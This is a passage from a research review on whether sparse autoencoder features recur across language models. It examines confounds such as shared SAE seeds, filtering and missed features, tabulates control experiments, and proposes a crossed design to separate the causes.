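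If two SAE features start in the same direction, and each keeps a cosine of c with it but otherwise moves in unrelated ways, the cosine between them is c². They count as a match if c is above about 0.84. For example, c = 0.9 gives a cosine of 0.81. A study that uses short training runs and a shared starting point could therefore report a high rate of recurrence even if the SAEs learned nothing in common. The effect might also persist in longer runs, because SAEs that start together may settle into similar solutions.

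Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and found good agreement. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. They think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not retrain any of the SAEs to check it.

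Adjacent layers can also match for a reason unrelated to the seed, because much of what one layer represents stays in the residual stream for the next. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the following layer. Stable latents reappear from almost any starting weights, so shared starting weights are unlikely to explain their matches. The GPT-2 result doesn't show how much of the agreement in Gemma Scope is real, but retraining one layer's SAE with a new seed would. The shared seed mainly casts doubt on Gemma Scope results that compare the directions of SAEs that could have had the same starting weights.

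Counting all the pairs with matching indices, like those in Ghosh and colleagues' examples, would be a fuller check of whether the SAEs began from the same weights. A random one-to-one pairing has one such pair on average, however large the dictionaries are, so hundreds would suggest that they did. The same count would help with Borobia and colleagues' pruning study.

### Filters

A filter can raise the recurrence rate by removing unmatched latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* defines a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1, to exclude latents that have collapsed or whose two directions barely agree. If 3,000 of 10,000 latents match and the filter removes 4,000 of the unmatched ones, the rate rises from 30% to 50%.

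Here the exact threshold makes little difference, because the cosines fall into two well-separated groups. Excluding collapsed latents is also sensible when measuring what the working parts of dictionaries have in common. But filtered and unfiltered rates are not comparable, and a filter that favours well-trained latents will probably favour recurring ones too. Applying the same filter to SAEs on an untrained model would show how much agreement the filter can create by itself.

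### When a shared feature fails to match

A low count of recurring features does not prove that models differ. An SAE can miss a feature that both models have, and its reconstruction error may not reveal the omission.

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE one latent per feature and set the average number of active latents to match the data. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE found three of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

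In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries within larger ones) found only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Two models could therefore share all 3,200 features while BatchTopK SAEs recovered only about 8% of them from each.

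This also suggests that common latents may recur because SAEs find them easily, rather than because they matter more to the model, since the reconstruction loss rewards SAEs for finding common features first. The percentages are illustrations rather than estimates for language models, because the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those of a real model, and TopK's large advantage did not carry over to the tests on Gemma.

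Lan and colleagues saw a similar problem in a real model. The middle and later layers of Pythia-70M looked clearly similar when compared using SAEs trained on 8.2 billion tokens, but some of the same pairs of layers showed almost no similarity when the team used its own SAEs, which had been trained less. They therefore do not conclude that models lack shared features when their method finds no match.

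The same caution applies to the untrained GPT-2. Its SAEs disagreed, but it may still have contained consistent structure, as Heap and colleagues' single-word latents suggest random networks do. The SAEs may have disagreed because their dictionaries had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Without enough latents to give each token its own, different runs could learn latents for different tokens.

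### What each control rules out

No single control deals with all the rival explanations:

| Control | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled neurons (Gurnee and colleagues) | 1–5% of neurons still pass | The matching rule |
| Two untrained Pythia-160M models, neurons (Dravid and colleagues) | 0.3% match, against 8.6% after training | Architecture, unprocessed text, the matching rule |
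| Several SAEs on one untrained GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Stable share collapses | The SAE's preferences, architecture, unprocessed text, the matching rule |
| New SAE seed on one trained model (Paulo and Belrose) | 42% of latents still match | A shared starting point |
| Pythia against Mamba (Wang and colleagues) | Mean correlation of 0.74, against 0.76 for two Pythia seeds | Architecture |
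| Trained against random Pythia-70M (Lan and colleagues) | About 1% of pairs remain | Unprocessed text, but only weakly |
| Explanations for random models (Heap and colleagues) | Scores overlap with trained models | Nothing; shows that explanation scores are not enough |
| Partly frozen SAEs (Korznikov and colleagues) | Scores close to trained SAEs | Nothing; shows that benchmark scores are not enough |

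Together, these results make it unlikely that the recurrence of neurons, or of stable latents within one model, is an artifact of the method. The evidence is weaker for latents matched by activation across models, because no control in the table rules out the text as the cause.

### A crossed design

Separating the explanations would take an experiment that changes five things independently: the language model's seed, the SAE's seed, the decomposition method, the text, and whether the weights are trained or random. Each explanation predicts a different pattern. In its pure form, each would look like this:

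| Main source of recurrence | Matches should survive | Matches should collapse |
|---|---|---|
| The task | New seeds, similar new text, another suitable method | With random weights |
| The text | New seeds, random weights | With text that has different statistics |
| The architecture | New seeds, new text, random weights | With a different architecture |
| A shared starting point | New text, random weights | With a new SAE seed |
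| The SAE's preferences | New seeds, new text, random weights | With a different method |
| The matching rule | Almost any change | With a stricter rule or baseline |

If recurrence comes from the text, the resulting prediction about networks with random weights applies to matches between activations, because randomizing the weights changes the feature directions. Testing the effect of architecture requires a separate comparison, such as Pythia with Mamba.

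Real recurrence probably has several sources, so it would be useful to measure how much each change to the task, text or decomposition method lowers the match rate, and for which latents. The total match rates alone could be misleading. If 60% of latents matched between trained models and 40% between random ones, the 20-point difference could understate the task's contribution. The 40% might be single-word latents that hardly exist in the trained models, in which case training could account for nearly all of the 60%.

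Random weights also can't separate the effects of different things a model learns, because they remove all of them. A model trained on text with its words shuffled could still learn how common each word is and which words appear in the same documents, but not grammar. Latents that recurred across normal models but were absent from models trained on shuffled text would depend on more than these word statistics. Researchers could also keep the text the same and change the task, for example by training a model to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.

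Researchers have filled part of the design:

| What changes | Neurons, trained | Neurons, random | Latents, trained | Latents, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE seed | Does not apply | Does not apply | Filled | Filled |
| Model seed | Filled | Filled | Average correlation only | Empty |
| Text that the model learns from | Only along with other changes | Does not apply | Only along with other changes | Does not apply |
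| Text that the SAE learns from | Does not apply | Does not apply | Filled for embedding models | Empty |
| Decomposition method | Does not apply | Does not apply | Partly filled | Empty |

Changing the SAE's training text usually seems to lower the match rate more than changing the seed alone, though the comparison is rough. Peng and colleagues found match rates of 26–59% across text collections for SAEs with 16,384 latents. When only the seed changed, the rate was 87.0% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768. If the seed-only rate at 16,384 latents lies between those two figures, the rates across text collections are mostly below it.

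Training these SAEs with a new seed changed which latents they learned, but almost the same share persisted in all the larger dictionaries. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% persisted with the original seed and 72.7% with the new one. At 32,768 latents, the figures were 48.5% and 48.8%. The share that persists is therefore not a fluke of one SAE training run, though this result also comes from one trained language model and one collection of text.

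The most informative missing comparison is between latents from two randomly initialized, untrained models with different seeds. Researchers would train an SAE on each model and match the latents by activation, as they do for trained models. A high match rate would mean that much of the agreement between trained models could come from the text alone. A low rate would remove the main weakness in the argument that features recur because of the task.

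This would take little compute. The Pythia models' starting weights are public, and Heap and colleagues needed only about an hour on one GPU for each version of Pythia-160M. However, they trained their SAEs on 100 million tokens, which is too few for reproducible directions, so a convincing version would need longer runs and several SAE seeds per model. It should also report single-token latents separately, because a random network is most likely to share these.
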